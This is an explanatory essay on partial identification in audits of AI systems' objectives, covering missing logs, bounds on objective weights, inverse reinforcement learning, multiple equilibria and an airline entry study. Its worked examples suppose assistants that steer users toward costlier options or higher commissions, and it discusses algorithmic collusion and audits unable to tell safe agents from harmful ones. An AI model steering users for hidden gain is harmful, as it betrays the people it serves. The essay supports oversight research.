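# Partial Identification in Audits of AI Objectives: What Bounds Can Show and Decide

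## What an auditor can and cannot learn from outcomes

An auditor of a pricing or recommendation system often has a record of what the system did, such as the prices it set or the posts it showed, but not its code. The auditor must infer the system's objective from that record. The objective might be profit, or some mix of profit and benefit to users, and usually several answers fit the record equally well. Partial identification is the branch of econometrics (the statistics of economic data) that deals with this situation. The analyst reports every answer that the data and a stated list of assumptions allow, instead of adding assumptions until one answer remains. The economist Charles Manski developed much of the approach for questions of public policy. Little work so far applies it to deployed AI systems.

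Most auditors have only a system's outputs to work with. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, explain that companies guard the design, training data and user logs of their algorithms as trade secrets, so outsiders can typically only try inputs and observe the outputs. A 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits, cited by Bekavac and Mayer (2026) in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, found only one that inspected source code. Bekavac and Mayer add that audits of outputs can show how a system behaves but not why.

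An audit of the grocery platform Instacart found a spread of prices that is compatible with three different purposes. For Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), volunteers put the same groceries from the same store into their online carts at the same time. About 74% of the items appeared at more than one price, and for those items the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest. Age, race, gender and income did not explain who saw the higher prices. The auditors describe Instacart's price optimization as a way to work out exactly how much a company can charge. Instacart replied that the tests were random and helped retailers learn what matters to customers and keep essentials affordable. It said that for Target, whose public prices it copied and marked up, it had been evaluating how much to add to cover Instacart's own operating costs.

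### Objectives, weights and identified sets

An objective is whatever the auditor's model has the system maximise. The system need not want anything, and no line of its code need contain the formula. Many objectives combine several goals, and an objective weight is the number that fixes how much one goal counts against another. A hotel-booking assistant might rank hotels by

w × commission + (1 − w) × benefit to the traveller,

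with w somewhere between 0 and 1. The auditor would like to know w.

The social network X scores posts for ranking by multiplying the predicted chance of each kind of engagement by a weight and adding up the results. Under the weights X disclosed in 2023, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. X released new code in January 2026 but withheld the weights "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). When X published weights in August 2026, the weight on replies had dropped from 13.5 to 5.0, as *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) notes. For about seven months, outsiders could read the formula but not its weights. Bekavac and Mayer call such components "parameter-dependent", meaning that a reader of the code can tell what they do but not how large their effect is.

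Outcome data are records of a system's prices, choices, rankings or results, and don't include its code or training. An auditor with unlimited outcome data and a list of assumptions has point identification if exactly one value of w fits them. If the data and assumptions rule out some values but leave several, the auditor has partial identification. The remaining values form the identified set, and its end points are the bounds. Bounds are sharp when they use all the information in the data and assumptions, so the auditor can't rule out any value inside them. For example, an auditor who could rule out only the values of w below 0.6 and above 0.9 would report the range from 0.6 to 0.9.

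### What more data cannot fix

Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, defines an identification problem as one that remains when an analyst combines given assumptions with unlimited observations from a given sampling process. The definition specifies unlimited observations to exclude sampling error, which comes from having a finite sample and shrinks as the sample grows. Manski (2026) observed in *Acceptance speech* that researchers routinely measure and report sampling error but usually assume that the data are good and the environment well understood. Missing data are a prominent case in which that assumption fails.

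Take a shopping assistant that sometimes steers users to a costlier option. Its operator's logs cover 80% of its decisions, and 30% of the logged decisions steer the user. The auditor wants the share among all decisions. Call the unknown rate of steering among the unlogged decisions q. Then

overall share = 0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × q = 0.24 + 0.20q.

Since q is a share, it lies between 0 and 1, so the overall share lies between 24% and 44%. This is the simplest form of a bound in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (Manski, 2003). The bound is sharp because every q from 0 to 1 is consistent with the logs. Its width, 20 percentage points, is the share of decisions that went unlogged.

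With 1,000 logged decisions, the 30% figure has a margin of error of about 2.8 points either way, at the conventional 95% confidence level. With a million, the margin is below a tenth of a point. The range from 24% to 44% doesn't narrow, because one more decision goes unrecorded for every four added to the log. Logging a larger fraction of decisions would narrow it. If the log covered 95% of decisions and the rate among them were still 30%, the range would run from 28.5% to 33.5%.

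The Instacart audit had a gap of this kind, because the team could use the records of only 193 of the 437 participants who reported prices. Without assumptions about the other 244, any share of the whole group, such as the share who saw the cheapest basket, can be narrowed only to a range 56 percentage points wide. The missing data weaken the 74% figure much less. An item that appears at two prices in the usable records was on offer at two prices, whatever the discarded records would have shown, so those records could only have raised the figure.

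Sometimes the algorithm's own decisions determine which outcomes are missing. A lender, for example, learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. In the theoretical setting of *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), such missing outcomes leave an algorithm's accuracy only partially identified. The data still determine the algorithm's score on the paper's fairness measure exactly, because that measure depends only on the decisions and on traits the analyst can observe.

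### The price of a single number

Many auditors would rather report 30% than "24% to 44%". They can do so by assuming that the unlogged decisions resemble the logged ones, which makes both q and the overall share 30%. But by Manski's Law of Decreasing Credibility, "the credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the ...". Logged data cannot contradict the assumption about q, because it concerns only decisions that left no record. Manski calls such assumptions non-refutable. In an audit, there may also be reason to doubt the assumption, because the operator usually decides what to log.

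The choice is not between assuming nothing and assuming everything. Weaker assumptions narrow the range part of the way:

| Assumption about the unlogged decisions | Their rate of steering (q) | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 24–44% |
| They steer at least as often as the logged ones | 30–100% | 30–44% |
| They steer at most twice as often | 0–60% | 24–36% |
| They steer exactly as often | 30% | 30% |

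An auditor can, however, use the logs to disprove a claim about all the decisions together. Suppose the operator says that the assistant steers users in no more than 20% of cases. The share would be 24% even if no unlogged decision steered anyone, so the claim is false. The auditor can't rule out a claim of "under 40%", but has no grounds to endorse it either.

Better data can help an auditor avoid part of this dilemma, and regulators are well placed to get it. The EU's Digital Services Act lets them demand that very large platforms explain the design and logic of their recommender systems. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (2026) announced on October 28 that it had ordered nine airlines, ride-sharing companies and food-delivery firms to hand over detailed information for a study of personalized pricing. Access varies widely in practice. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from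 Strategy Graphs* (2026) describes a range from an authority with the full code, price histories and training data to one with only part of the price history. Even the code an auditor gets can be incomplete. In X's 2025 release, Bekavac and Mayer counted 13 places where the running system depended on a model, service, list or setting that the company had left out.

### When everyone else adapts too

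Missing logs are a fairly mild problem, because the unlogged decisions have a definite rate of steering and the auditor knows the limits it must lie within. Objectives are harder to identify, because the system and the users, rivals and regulators around it all respond to one another. Economists call the outcome an equilibrium when each party's behaviour is a best response to the others', so that nobody gains by changing course alone. A market may have several equilibria. An equilibrium price depends on every party's objectives, and the auditor wants to recover only the system's.

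A firm's outcomes can depend on its rivals' choices as well as its own. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in the working paper behind *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), had to infer which stations adopted it from sudden breaks in their pricing. Where two stations shared a market, margins rose only if both had adopted. An auditor looking at one station's margin would therefore see different results from the same decision to automate, depending on whether the competitor had also adopted.

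High prices need not come from an aim to collude, either. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) prove this in a theoretical model of two sellers in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*. The first seller deploys a learning algorithm that, over time, earns about as much as the best single fixed price would have earned. The second then chooses any pricing policy that earns it at least as much as random pricing would. Prices end up within a constant factor of the monopoly price, and the paper's numerical estimate of that factor is about 0.74 or more. This happens even if the second seller ignores the first one's prices and so cannot threaten to punish a price cut. Each seller maximises only its own revenue. From the price level alone, an auditor could not distinguish this pair from two sellers whose objectives included each other's profit.

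Users also adapt to the system. A recommender changes what people see, which changes what they do, and their behaviour becomes data for its next round of training. *Social Physics* (2026) points out that such systems often run with no untreated control group, so there may be nobody whose behaviour shows what would have happened otherwise. Statisticians call a prediction performative when it changes the outcome it predicts. In an example from *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a navigation program names the fastest route, many drivers take it, and the route jams. Someone who saw only the resulting traffic might conclude that the program was not designed to find fast routes.

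Experiments remove some of the ambiguity about what caused an outcome. Audits of personalization usually compare accounts that differ in both displayed traits, such as age, and behaviour, so their results combine the platform's responses to both. Morosini and colleagues separated these responses on X by running 1,120 accounts with AI agents after the 2024 US election. Accounts with the same persona followed the same rule of behaviour but could display a different age, gender or location, so the experiment can isolate how the platform responds to a displayed age. It also showed that the algorithmic feed carried more toxic, political and right-leaning content than the chronological one. Neither result identifies the feed's objective. If right-leaning posts drew more replies, a feed that rewarded replies could look much the same as one that rewarded right-leaning posts.

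Platforms' own experiments can have the same weakness. For AI travel agents, *TourMart* (2026) notes that a standard test, which compares booking rates for different messages, gives the same result whether a message steered the traveller to a poor match with a higher commission or to a better trip.

Finally, the system may change because of outside events or because it is being audited. A 2023 study in *Science* estimated how Facebook's feed algorithm affected users' exposure to misinformation. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) showed that temporary emergency measures after the 2020 US election had reduced misinformation in the study's control group, which was using that algorithm. According to Courthouse News, the 2023 researchers replied that their comparison was with the algorithm in use at the time. That is a fair reply,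 but using that algorithm as the baseline limits what anyone can infer about the feed in an ordinary month. Instacart ended its price tests within weeks of the audit, according to Fortune (2025), so prices collected afterwards would come from a different system.

### Three questions an audit can ask

When two explanations predict the same records, no analysis of those records can tell them apart. *Post-Audit Mirage* (2026) states this as a theorem about checking AI agents before deployment. Suppose a safe agent, which should be deployed, and a harmful one, which should be held back, would generate the same distribution of records. Any rule based on the records must then deploy, hold or abstain with the same probabilities for both. If it abstains with probability r, its probabilities of deploying and holding add up to 1 − r. Deploying the harmful agent and holding back the safe one are both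 errors, so the chance of error is at least (1 − r)/2 for at least one of the agents. If the rule abstains 20% of the time, that chance is at least 40%.

The theorem applies only when the explanations that fit the records require different decisions, which depends on the auditor's question. The most demanding question is "What is the system's objective?", because the auditor cannot answer it from the records if more than one objective fits them.

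An auditor can determine whether a weight exceeds a threshold if the whole identified set lies on one side of it. The hotel assistant's weight on commission, w, lies between 0.6 and 0.9. If a rule forbids giving commission more weight than the traveller's benefit, the limit is 0.5. Every value in the range exceeds that limit, so the auditor can conclude that the assistant breaks the rule without knowing the exact value of w. If the limit were 0.7, the records would not show whether the assistant complies, and the regulator would need some principle for acting on a range.

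An auditor can also test whether the assistant's conduct fits any permitted objective, without estimating weights. Suppose the rules let the assistant rank hotels by price, guest rating and distance, with any weighting, but not by commission. The auditor finds that it regularly ranks one hotel above another that is cheaper, better rated and closer. No mixture of the permitted goals produces that ranking, so the assistant's objective must include something else, even if the auditor can't identify it. This inference assumes that the auditor has seen every feature the rules allow the assistant to consider. If the higher-ranked hotel also offered free cancellation, and the rules allowed the assistant to consider that, the ranking could fit a permitted objective.

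A pass is weaker evidence than a failure here, because conduct that fits a permitted objective may also fit forbidden ones. How strong that evidence is depends on how much the auditor knows. In experiments with pricing algorithms, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) found that a regulator with very limited knowledge of a seller's costs may fail to detect prices above the competitive level. If the seller's costs could be almost anything, a high price will nearly always be consistent with competition at some possible cost.

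## Why one agent's behaviour fits many objectives

An auditor's easiest case is one agent acting alone in an environment whose workings the auditor knows, with unlimited records of its actions. Even then, the records fit many objectives. Inverse reinforcement learning, a field of machine learning that infers an agent's objective from its behaviour, has studied this case closely. Economists study the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and find that they have arrived at similar mathematics. Both fields usually study people rather than AI systems. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips.

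A state is the situation the agent faces, such as a traveller's search and the hotels on offer, and an action is something the agent can do there. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function assigns each step a number that can depend on the state, the action and the next state. The agent's objective is its total reward over time. The auditor observes the policy and wants to infer the reward function. This requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how well the agent pursues its objective.

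### What a choice frequency reveals

A common behavioural model is softmax choice. The agent usually picks the better option but sometimes errs, and it errs more often when the options are close. For a single decision between options A and B, with rewards r(A) and r(B),

probability of A = exp(β × r(A)) / [exp(β × r(A)) + exp(β × r(B))].

The number β measures the agent's precision. With β near zero the agent chooses almost at random, and with a very large β it almost never errs. Dividing the probability of A by the probability of B and taking the natural logarithm gives

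log(probability of A / probability of B) = β × (r(A) − r(B)).

If the agent chooses A 73% of the time, the left side is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. The auditor therefore learns only that β times the difference in rewards is about 1. If β is 1, rewards of 11 and 10 fit the record as well as rewards of 1 and 0, because only the difference enters the formula.

An auditor who doesn't know β can't determine the size of the difference. A difference of 10 with β at 0.1 also produces 73%, and so does a difference of 0.1 with β at 10. A company with a strong interest in commissions and erratic software can therefore look exactly like one with a weak interest and precise software. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) follows the usual practice of fixing the noise level at 1, so its rewards are in units of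 noise, not dollars.

An agent that never made mistakes would reveal less about its rewards than the softmax agent does. If it chose A every time, the auditor would know only that A's reward was at least as high as B's. The softmax agent's mistakes are informative because their frequency depends on how much reward it loses by making them.

### Rewards that change while behaviour stays the same

When an agent makes a series of decisions, there is a further ambiguity. Take a reward function R₁ and attach any number Φ(s) to each state s, with zero for states where the task ends. Then define a new reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a:

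R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the weight the agent gives to the next step relative to the present one, which the auditor is assumed to know. This change is called potential shaping. The agent receives a bonus for entering a state and loses the same bonus on leaving, so over a whole run everything cancels except the term for the starting state, which the agent's actions can't change.

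Suppose a booking assistant receives a reward of 10 when a traveller books and nothing otherwise. If γ is 1, and the state "traveller is viewing a hotel page" has a potential of 4 while every other state has zero, the new reward function gives the assistant 4 when the traveller opens a page. It gives another 6 if the traveller then books, and takes away 4 if the traveller leaves. The totals are still 10 with a booking and 0 without one, so the assistant behaves the same way. Its behaviour is therefore no evidence that its developers valued page views for their own sake, though someone who read the second reward function might conclude that they did.

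*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) describes another change that doesn't affect behaviour. If an action can lead to several outcomes, an analyst can move reward from one outcome to another as long as the average stays the same. Suppose half of the travellers who receive a certain message go on to book. A reward of 10 per booking and a reward of 5 per message sent then both average 5 per message, so an auditor who watches the assistant in this market can't tell which of the two it is maximising. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a softmax agent with a known β, two reward functions produce the same policy exactly when some combination of these two kinds of change turns one into the other.

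With S states and A actions, the auditor must find S × A average rewards. The observed probabilities provide only S × (A − 1) independent numbers, because they must add up to 1 in each state. The auditor is therefore one number short in each state, which is the freedom to choose Φ. Many analysts close the gap by fixing the reward of one action in every state, such as by setting the reward for showing no hotel to zero. Rawat and Rust warn that this is "far from innocuous". If the fixed value is wrong, the model still fits the behaviour perfectly but may mispredict what the agent would do elsewhere.

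A perfect fit proves little about an agent's objective, because an analyst can always set the reward for each action to the logarithm of its observed probability. For the agent above, that gives A a reward of −0.31 and B a reward of −1.31, which differ by 1 as required. The method also works for long sequences of decisions, because under these rewards every state has the same future value, zero, and the immediate rewards alone reproduce the agent's behaviour. An assistant that recommends cheap hotels today to win larger commissions later would therefore appear simply to prefer cheap hotels.

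How much remains open depends on the kind of data. Skalse and colleagues work this out for several sources, assuming unlimited data and a correct behavioural model:

| What the analyst observes | What remains open about the reward function |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Softmax choice probabilities in every state, with β known | Potential shaping, and moving reward between outcomes |
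| Records of a softmax agent's runs, with β known | The same, plus all rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
| Noisy rankings of any two pieces of behaviour, with β known | Only the rewards for impossible steps |

Outcome data correspond at best to the third row. The last row describes an evaluator who compares pieces of behaviour of any length and makes more mistakes when two pieces are close in value. Developers collect similar comparisons from people to train AI systems, but market records don't contain them. Noise helps here too, because error-free rankings would show only which piece was better, not by how much.

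### When the ambiguity is harmless

An auditor may not need to choose among the remaining reward functions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat both the data and the answer to the auditor's question as things one could compute from the reward function. Write f(R) for the behaviour that reward R would produce and g(R) for the answer it would imply. The ambiguity is harmless if

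f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

If all the reward functions that the data can't distinguish imply the same answer to an audit question, that answer is point-identified even though the reward function is only partially identified.

For a softmax agent, Skalse and Abate prove that all the remaining rewards rank every policy in the same order, provided the environment stays the same. An auditor who assumes the wrong β still gets the right ranking, because the mistake only scales the rewards up or down. For an agent that always acts optimally, the remaining rewards are only guaranteed to have the same best policies, and except in trivial cases they can rank the others differently.

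This suggests that an audit should report only what all the remaining reward functions have in common. In the booking example, a run that ends in a booking is worth 10 more than one that doesn't under both the original and shaped rewards. The two rewards differ on whether a page view has any value of its own. An auditor with only the behaviour could report that the assistant favours bookings, and by how much in units of noise, but could not determine the value of page views.

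Some of the shared features are useful to a regulator. Van der Laan and colleagues show that the difference in value between any two policies is the same under every reward that fits a softmax agent's behaviour, because potential shaping changes the value of all policies by the same amount. The agent's predicted behaviour after losing one of its options is also the same under all these rewards. If a regulator is considering a ban on one type of message, the auditor can therefore use the log-probability reward to calculate how the assistant would behave after the ban and how much its objective would suffer, even if that reward is not the true one.

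These predictions assume that travellers respond to the assistant's actions as they did before. If they don't, the predictions may no longer agree. Suppose the share of travellers who book after receiving the message falls from 50% to 20%. An assistant that earns 10 per booking now gets an average of 2 per message, while one that earns 5 per message still gets 5. The first might stop sending the message, while the second would continue. Skalse and Abate prove that agreement is not guaranteed in general after such a change. Even if the new environment differs only slightly from the old one, the rewards that fit the old behaviour can be as far apart in the new environment as their measure of distance allows. Observing the agent in a second environment can distinguish some of these rewards.

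Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) tried an audit of this kind on a language model in *The Alignment Auditor*. They trained the model to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, so they knew what the audit ought to recover. They paired the trained model's answers with the original model's answers to the same prompts and treated the trained model's answer as preferred. From these pairs they inferred a probability distribution over reward functions, which narrowed as they added data. When they then trained the original model on the average of the inferred rewards, toxicity fell about as much as it had with the classifier.

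That is good evidence that the inferred reward works for retraining, but weaker evidence that the audit found the model's objective, because any reward that leads to the same behaviour would pass the same test. Some of the narrowing also came from assumptions, since Bou and colleagues treated the reward as a weighted sum of features of the text and fixed the noise level in advance. Their measure of ambiguity is the overall volume of the distribution, which can shrink while the weight on one feature stays as uncertain as before.

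### Goals and planning errors

So far we have assumed that the agent chooses well apart from random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They write about people, whose errors are often systematic, but their argument is theoretical and applies to any agent. They divide the agent into a reward function R and a planner p, the process that turns the reward into behaviour, including any biases. The observer sees only the policy π and looks for pairs (p, R) that satisfy p(R) = π.

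Every reward function belongs to some pair of planner and reward function that produces the policy π, because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward is. An assistant that steers travellers to overpriced hotels might be pursuing commission well or the travellers' benefit very badly. For any pair that fits, there is also another that reverses both parts, so an agent that is excellent at maximising commission behaves exactly like one that is hopeless at minimising it. More data can't identify the right pair, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows the policy completely.

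Preferring simpler explanations barely helps an auditor distinguish an objective from its opposite, even if the second story seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair as the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. By this measure, the reversed pair needs only a couple of minus signs more than the original. Some absurd pairs are also very simple. One combines a reward of zero for everything with a planner that just carries out π. Another combines a reward of 1 for doing whatever π prescribes with a planner that takes the largest immediate reward. Each needs only a few instructions beyond those that describe π. No pair that fits can be much shorter, since anyone who has the pair can compute π from it.

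Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that the pair a sensible person would choose is more complex than the absurd ones, because it must specify which of the agent's actions are mistakes and how serious they are. This is the weakest part of the argument. Complicated behaviour can come from a complicated goal and planner, and describing those two might then be the shortest way to describe the behaviour. Even if the conjecture is false, the reversed pair remains a problem.

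An auditor can still infer something about the agent's objective, but only by making an assumption about its competence that the behaviour can't confirm or refute. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that minimal assumptions will be enough, and a theorem by Skalse and Abate gives some grounds for that. If the agent takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best ones most often, an auditor who wrongly models it as a softmax agent will still identify the best actions correctly. For the agent that chooses A 73% of the time, assuming that it takes the best actions most often excludes every reward function that ranks B equal to or above A, including the reversed one.

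The same assumption can put a limit on an objective weight. Suppose the hotel assistant, with weight w on commission and 1 − w on the traveller's benefit, recommends hotel A over hotel B 73% of the time. Hotel A pays 3 units more commission and gives the traveller 1 unit less benefit, so its score is higher by

3w − (1 − w) = 4w − 1.

Without any assumption about competence, w could be anything from 0 to 1. If the auditor assumes that the assistant recommends the higher-scoring hotel more often than not, 4w − 1 must be positive, so w is above 0.25. That would be enough to show a breach of a rule capping the weight on commission at 0.25. Under the stronger assumption that the assistant follows the softmax model with β between 0.5 and 2, w lies between 0.375 and 0.75. Only an exact value of β gives a single value of w. For example, β = 1 gives w = 0.5.

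An auditor of software may have better grounds than an observer of people for making assumptions about the planner, the process that turns goals into actions. For example, X's published code revealed much of its planner even while the company withheld its ranking weights. An auditor of a language-model agent usually has no comparable description.

Even the modest assumption that an agent's most frequent choice is the best one can fail when decisions come in sequence. An agent that allows for its own future mistakes may avoid the best plan because it would be easy to get wrong. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller who takes a direct train although a route with several changes would be slightly faster if every connection worked. An auditor who made the assumption might infer that the traveller dislikes changing trains, when the traveller only wanted to arrive early and expected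 to miss a connection.

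## Bounds when the market has several possible equilibria

When two agents respond to each other, an auditor who knows both objectives may still be unable to predict what the agents will do. Suppose a town has enough demand for one delivery service but not for two, and two companies each use an AI agent to decide whether to enter. If either agent enters, the other earns more by staying out. Either agent entering alone is therefore an equilibrium, and the agents' objectives don't determine which equilibrium will occur.

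Economists call a model incomplete if it allows several outcomes in some situations and doesn't specify which will occur. In 2003, Elie Tamer distinguished such models from incoherent ones, which allow no outcome in some situations. The distinction mattered because earlier econometricians had often required a model to predict exactly one outcome in every situation, as *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari 2020) explains. An entry model meets that requirement only if at least one firm's entry has no effect on the other's profit, so the requirement excluded the interaction that researchers wanted to measure.

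This gap would remain even if the auditor had a complete record of every market, because the theory has no rule for choosing among equilibria.

An incomplete model can still limit what the data may look like. The following simple game comes from Jovanovic (1989), *Observable Implications of Models with Multiple Equilibria*, and Galichon and Henry (2011) work through it in *Set identification in models with multiple equilibria*. Each of two firms decides whether to act, for instance by adopting a shared technical standard. Acting has a random cost between 0 and 1, and brings a gain of θ only if the other firm acts too. "Neither acts" is always an equilibrium, because a firm that acted alone would bear the cost and gain nothing. "Both act" is also an equilibrium when both costs are below θ, which happens with probability θ². The share of markets in which both act, p, therefore can't exceed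 θ², so θ is at least √p. If both firms act in 25% of markets, θ lies between 0.5 and 1. The data give no upper limit below 1, because the firms may have stayed out of many markets where acting together would have been profitable.

### An entry game with two AI agents

In each market, agent 1 gains e₁ if it enters alone and e₁ − d₁ if agent 2 also enters. Agent 2 gains e₂ or e₂ − d₂ in the same way. An agent that stays out gains 0. The values of e₁ and e₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1 across markets, and both agents observe them. The auditor knows this distribution but sees only who entered. The auditor wants to find d₁ and d₂, the amounts each agent loses when the other enters, which also lie between 0 and 1.

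An agent whose gain exceeds its loss from competition enters whatever the other does. Otherwise it enters only if the other stays out. That leaves four cases:

| Gains in the market | Equilibrium outcomes | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ above d₁, e₂ above d₂ | Both enter | (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) |
| e₁ above d₁, e₂ below d₂ | Only agent 1 enters | d₂(1 − d₁) |
| e₁ below d₁, e₂ above d₂ | Only agent 2 enters | d₁(1 − d₂) |
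| e₁ below d₁, e₂ below d₂ | Either agent enters alone | d₁d₂ |

The model gives an exact probability for "both enter" but a range for "only agent 1". The probability of "only agent 1" is lowest, at d₂(1 − d₁), if agent 2 gets every market in the last row. It is highest if agent 1 gets them all, at d₂(1 − d₁) + d₁d₂ = d₂. By the same reasoning, the probability of "only agent 2" lies between d₁(1 − d₂) and d₁.

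Suppose both agents enter in 25% of markets, only agent 1 in 40% and only agent 2 in 35%. Then

(1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) = 0.25,

d₂(1 − d₁) ≤ 0.40 ≤ d₂,

d₁(1 − d₂) ≤ 0.35 ≤ d₁.

So d₁ is at least 0.35 and d₂ is at least 0.40. Because (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) = 0.25, each lower limit implies an upper limit on the other number. If d₂ is 0.40, then d₁ is 1 − 0.25/0.60, or 0.583. If d₁ is 0.35, then d₂ is 1 − 0.25/0.65, or 0.615. The identified set is the piece of the curve between those two points.

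The two ranges alone don't show which pairs of values are possible. For example, d₁ = 0.35 and d₂ = 0.40 are each within their range, but the pair isn't on the curve because both agents would then enter in 39% of markets.

The auditor can conclude that each agent loses from the other's entry. If the operator of agent 1 says its agent ignores competitors, the claim is false, since d₁ can't be zero. But the auditor can't determine which agent loses more. Agent 1 loses more at one end of the curve, agent 2 loses more at the other, and they lose the same amount at d₁ = d₂ = 0.5.

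The good fit is not evidence for the model, because any three shares that add up to 100% fit some values of d₁ and d₂. Only a market that neither agent entered would have contradicted the model. But the records can rule out a rival model in which each agent observes only its own gain. Under that model, the two decisions would be independent. Since agent 1 enters 65% of markets and agent 2 enters 60%, both would enter 39% of them and neither would enter 14%, but the actual figures are 25% and zero.

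### What a selection rule adds

An auditor who wants a single answer can assume a selection rule, which determines who enters when either agent could enter alone. Four plausible rules give four different answers from the same records:

| Who enters when either agent could | d₁ | d₂ | Agent that loses more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agent 1 | 0.583 | 0.400 | Agent 1 |
| Always agent 2 | 0.350 | 0.615 | Agent 2 |
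| Each agent half the time | 0.474 | 0.524 | Agent 2 |
| The agent with the larger gain | 0.452 | 0.544 | Agent 2 |

All four rules reproduce the observed shares exactly, so the records give no reason to prefer one over another. Agent 2 loses more under three of the four, but the number of rules that agree isn't evidence that the result is true. Under a rule that gave agent 1 slightly more than 60% of the contested markets, agent 1 would lose more.

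Economists have used rules like these on real markets. Molinari cites a 1992 study of airline entry in which Steven Berry tried one rule where the incumbent moves first and another where the most profitable firm does. She warns that the choice of rule can affect the results considerably, and that data and theory may give no reason to prefer one. An auditor of software could have such a reason. If timestamps show that agent 1 always commits before agent 2 decides, agent 1 will take the contested markets, and the timestamps are evidence for the first row of the table.

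Researchers can also get a single answer by counting the entrants and ignoring which firms they are. The count doesn't depend on the selection rule here, because every contested market gets exactly one entrant. But it gives only one equation for two unknowns, so researchers who use it usually assume that firms affect each other equally. That assumption would give d₁ = d₂ = 0.5 here, but it rules out in advance that one agent loses more than the other. With more firms, even the count can be ambiguous, because a market might support either one large firm or two small ones.

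### When bounds use all the information

Bounds on an incomplete model are sharp if every value inside them would reproduce the data under some selection rule. Trying out all the rules is hopeless, since a rule can depend on anything about a market, including things the auditor can't see. Galichon and Henry prove that there is no need to. For games without randomised choices, a value θ belongs to the identified set exactly when

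P(A) ≤ L(A; θ) for every group of outcomes A.

Here P(A) is the share of markets in which the outcome belongs to group A, and L(A; θ) is the probability, if θ is the true value, that at least one equilibrium belongs to A. The condition is necessary because, if firms always play an equilibrium, an outcome in A can occur only in markets where A contains an equilibrium. The proof also shows that when the condition holds for every group, some selection rule reproduces the data exactly.

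In the entry game, the group with the single outcome "only agent 1 enters" gives 0.40 ≤ d₂. The group "both enter or only agent 2 enters" gives 0.60 ≤ 1 − d₂(1 − d₁), or equivalently d₂(1 − d₁) ≤ 0.40. Six such groups produce all the limits above, so the curve is sharp.

The number of groups grows very quickly with the number of firms. With six firms, there are 64 possible combinations of entrants and about 18 quintillion groups. Ciliberto and Tamer (2009), in *Market structure and multiple equilibria in airline markets*, use a much shorter list of conditions. They require only that the share of each single outcome be no lower than the probability that it is the unique equilibrium and no higher than the probability that it is one of the equilibria. For six firms, this gives 128 conditions for each type of market.

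When two firms each choose whether to enter and neither randomises, the short list is already sharp. In larger games it may give an outer region, which contains every value that fits but may also contain some that don't. An auditor can safely use an outer region to rule values out, but may miss a breach if the region includes a permitted value that the full list would have excluded.

That loss can be large. Beresteanu, Molchanov and Molinari (2011), in *Sharp Identification Regions in Models with Convex Moment Predictions*, developed a method that also covers mixed strategies, in which firms randomise. They simulated 360 versions of a two-firm entry game that allowed mixed strategies. Their sharp regions were between 20% and 97% smaller than the regions from the short list, and at least 25% smaller in 94% of the versions.

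Mixed strategies make no difference to the example with the two AI agents. If the agents had randomised in contested markets, both would sometimes have stayed out, and the records contain no market where both did.

### Six types of airline in 2,742 markets

Ciliberto and Tamer's study shows how the method works on a real industry, though the airlines they studied were run by people rather than AI. They defined a market as a trip between two airports and collected data on 2,742 markets between large US cities in the second quarter of 2001. They modelled American, Delta, United and Southwest individually, and combined the other carriers into a group of medium-sized national airlines and a group of small low-cost airlines.

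In their model, an airline's profit in a market depends on market features such as population and distance, on the airline's costs and its presence at the two airports, and on which rivals serve the market. It also depends on a part that the airlines know but the researchers don't, which is assumed to be normally distributed. For each candidate set of parameter values, Ciliberto and Tamer simulated this unknown part many times and listed the equilibria each time. An outcome counted towards the upper bound on its probability whenever it was an equilibrium, and towards the lower bound only when it was the sole equilibrium. They kept the parameter values whose bounds fitted the observed frequencies, with an allowance for sampling error, so the ranges they report are 95% confidence sets.

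One version of the model gave each airline its own effect on its rivals' profits. The effects are on the model's own scale, not in dollars:

| Airline entering the market | Effect on rivals' profits |
|---|---|
| United | −10.1 to −4.9 |
| Delta | −10.0 to −8.6 |
| American | −10.9 to −8.8 |
| Medium-sized national carriers | −11.5 to −9.4 |
| Southwest | −12.9 to −11.0 |
| Small low-cost carriers | −19.6 to −14.6 |

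Every range lies below zero, so each airline's entry hurts its rivals. Small low-cost carriers hurt them most, while the ranges for American and Delta overlap too much to rank the two. Southwest's range lies just beyond American's, but the two ranges overlap once the effects of population and distance can differ by airline. The result for small low-cost carriers holds in most versions of the model, but not in one that leaves out airport presence.

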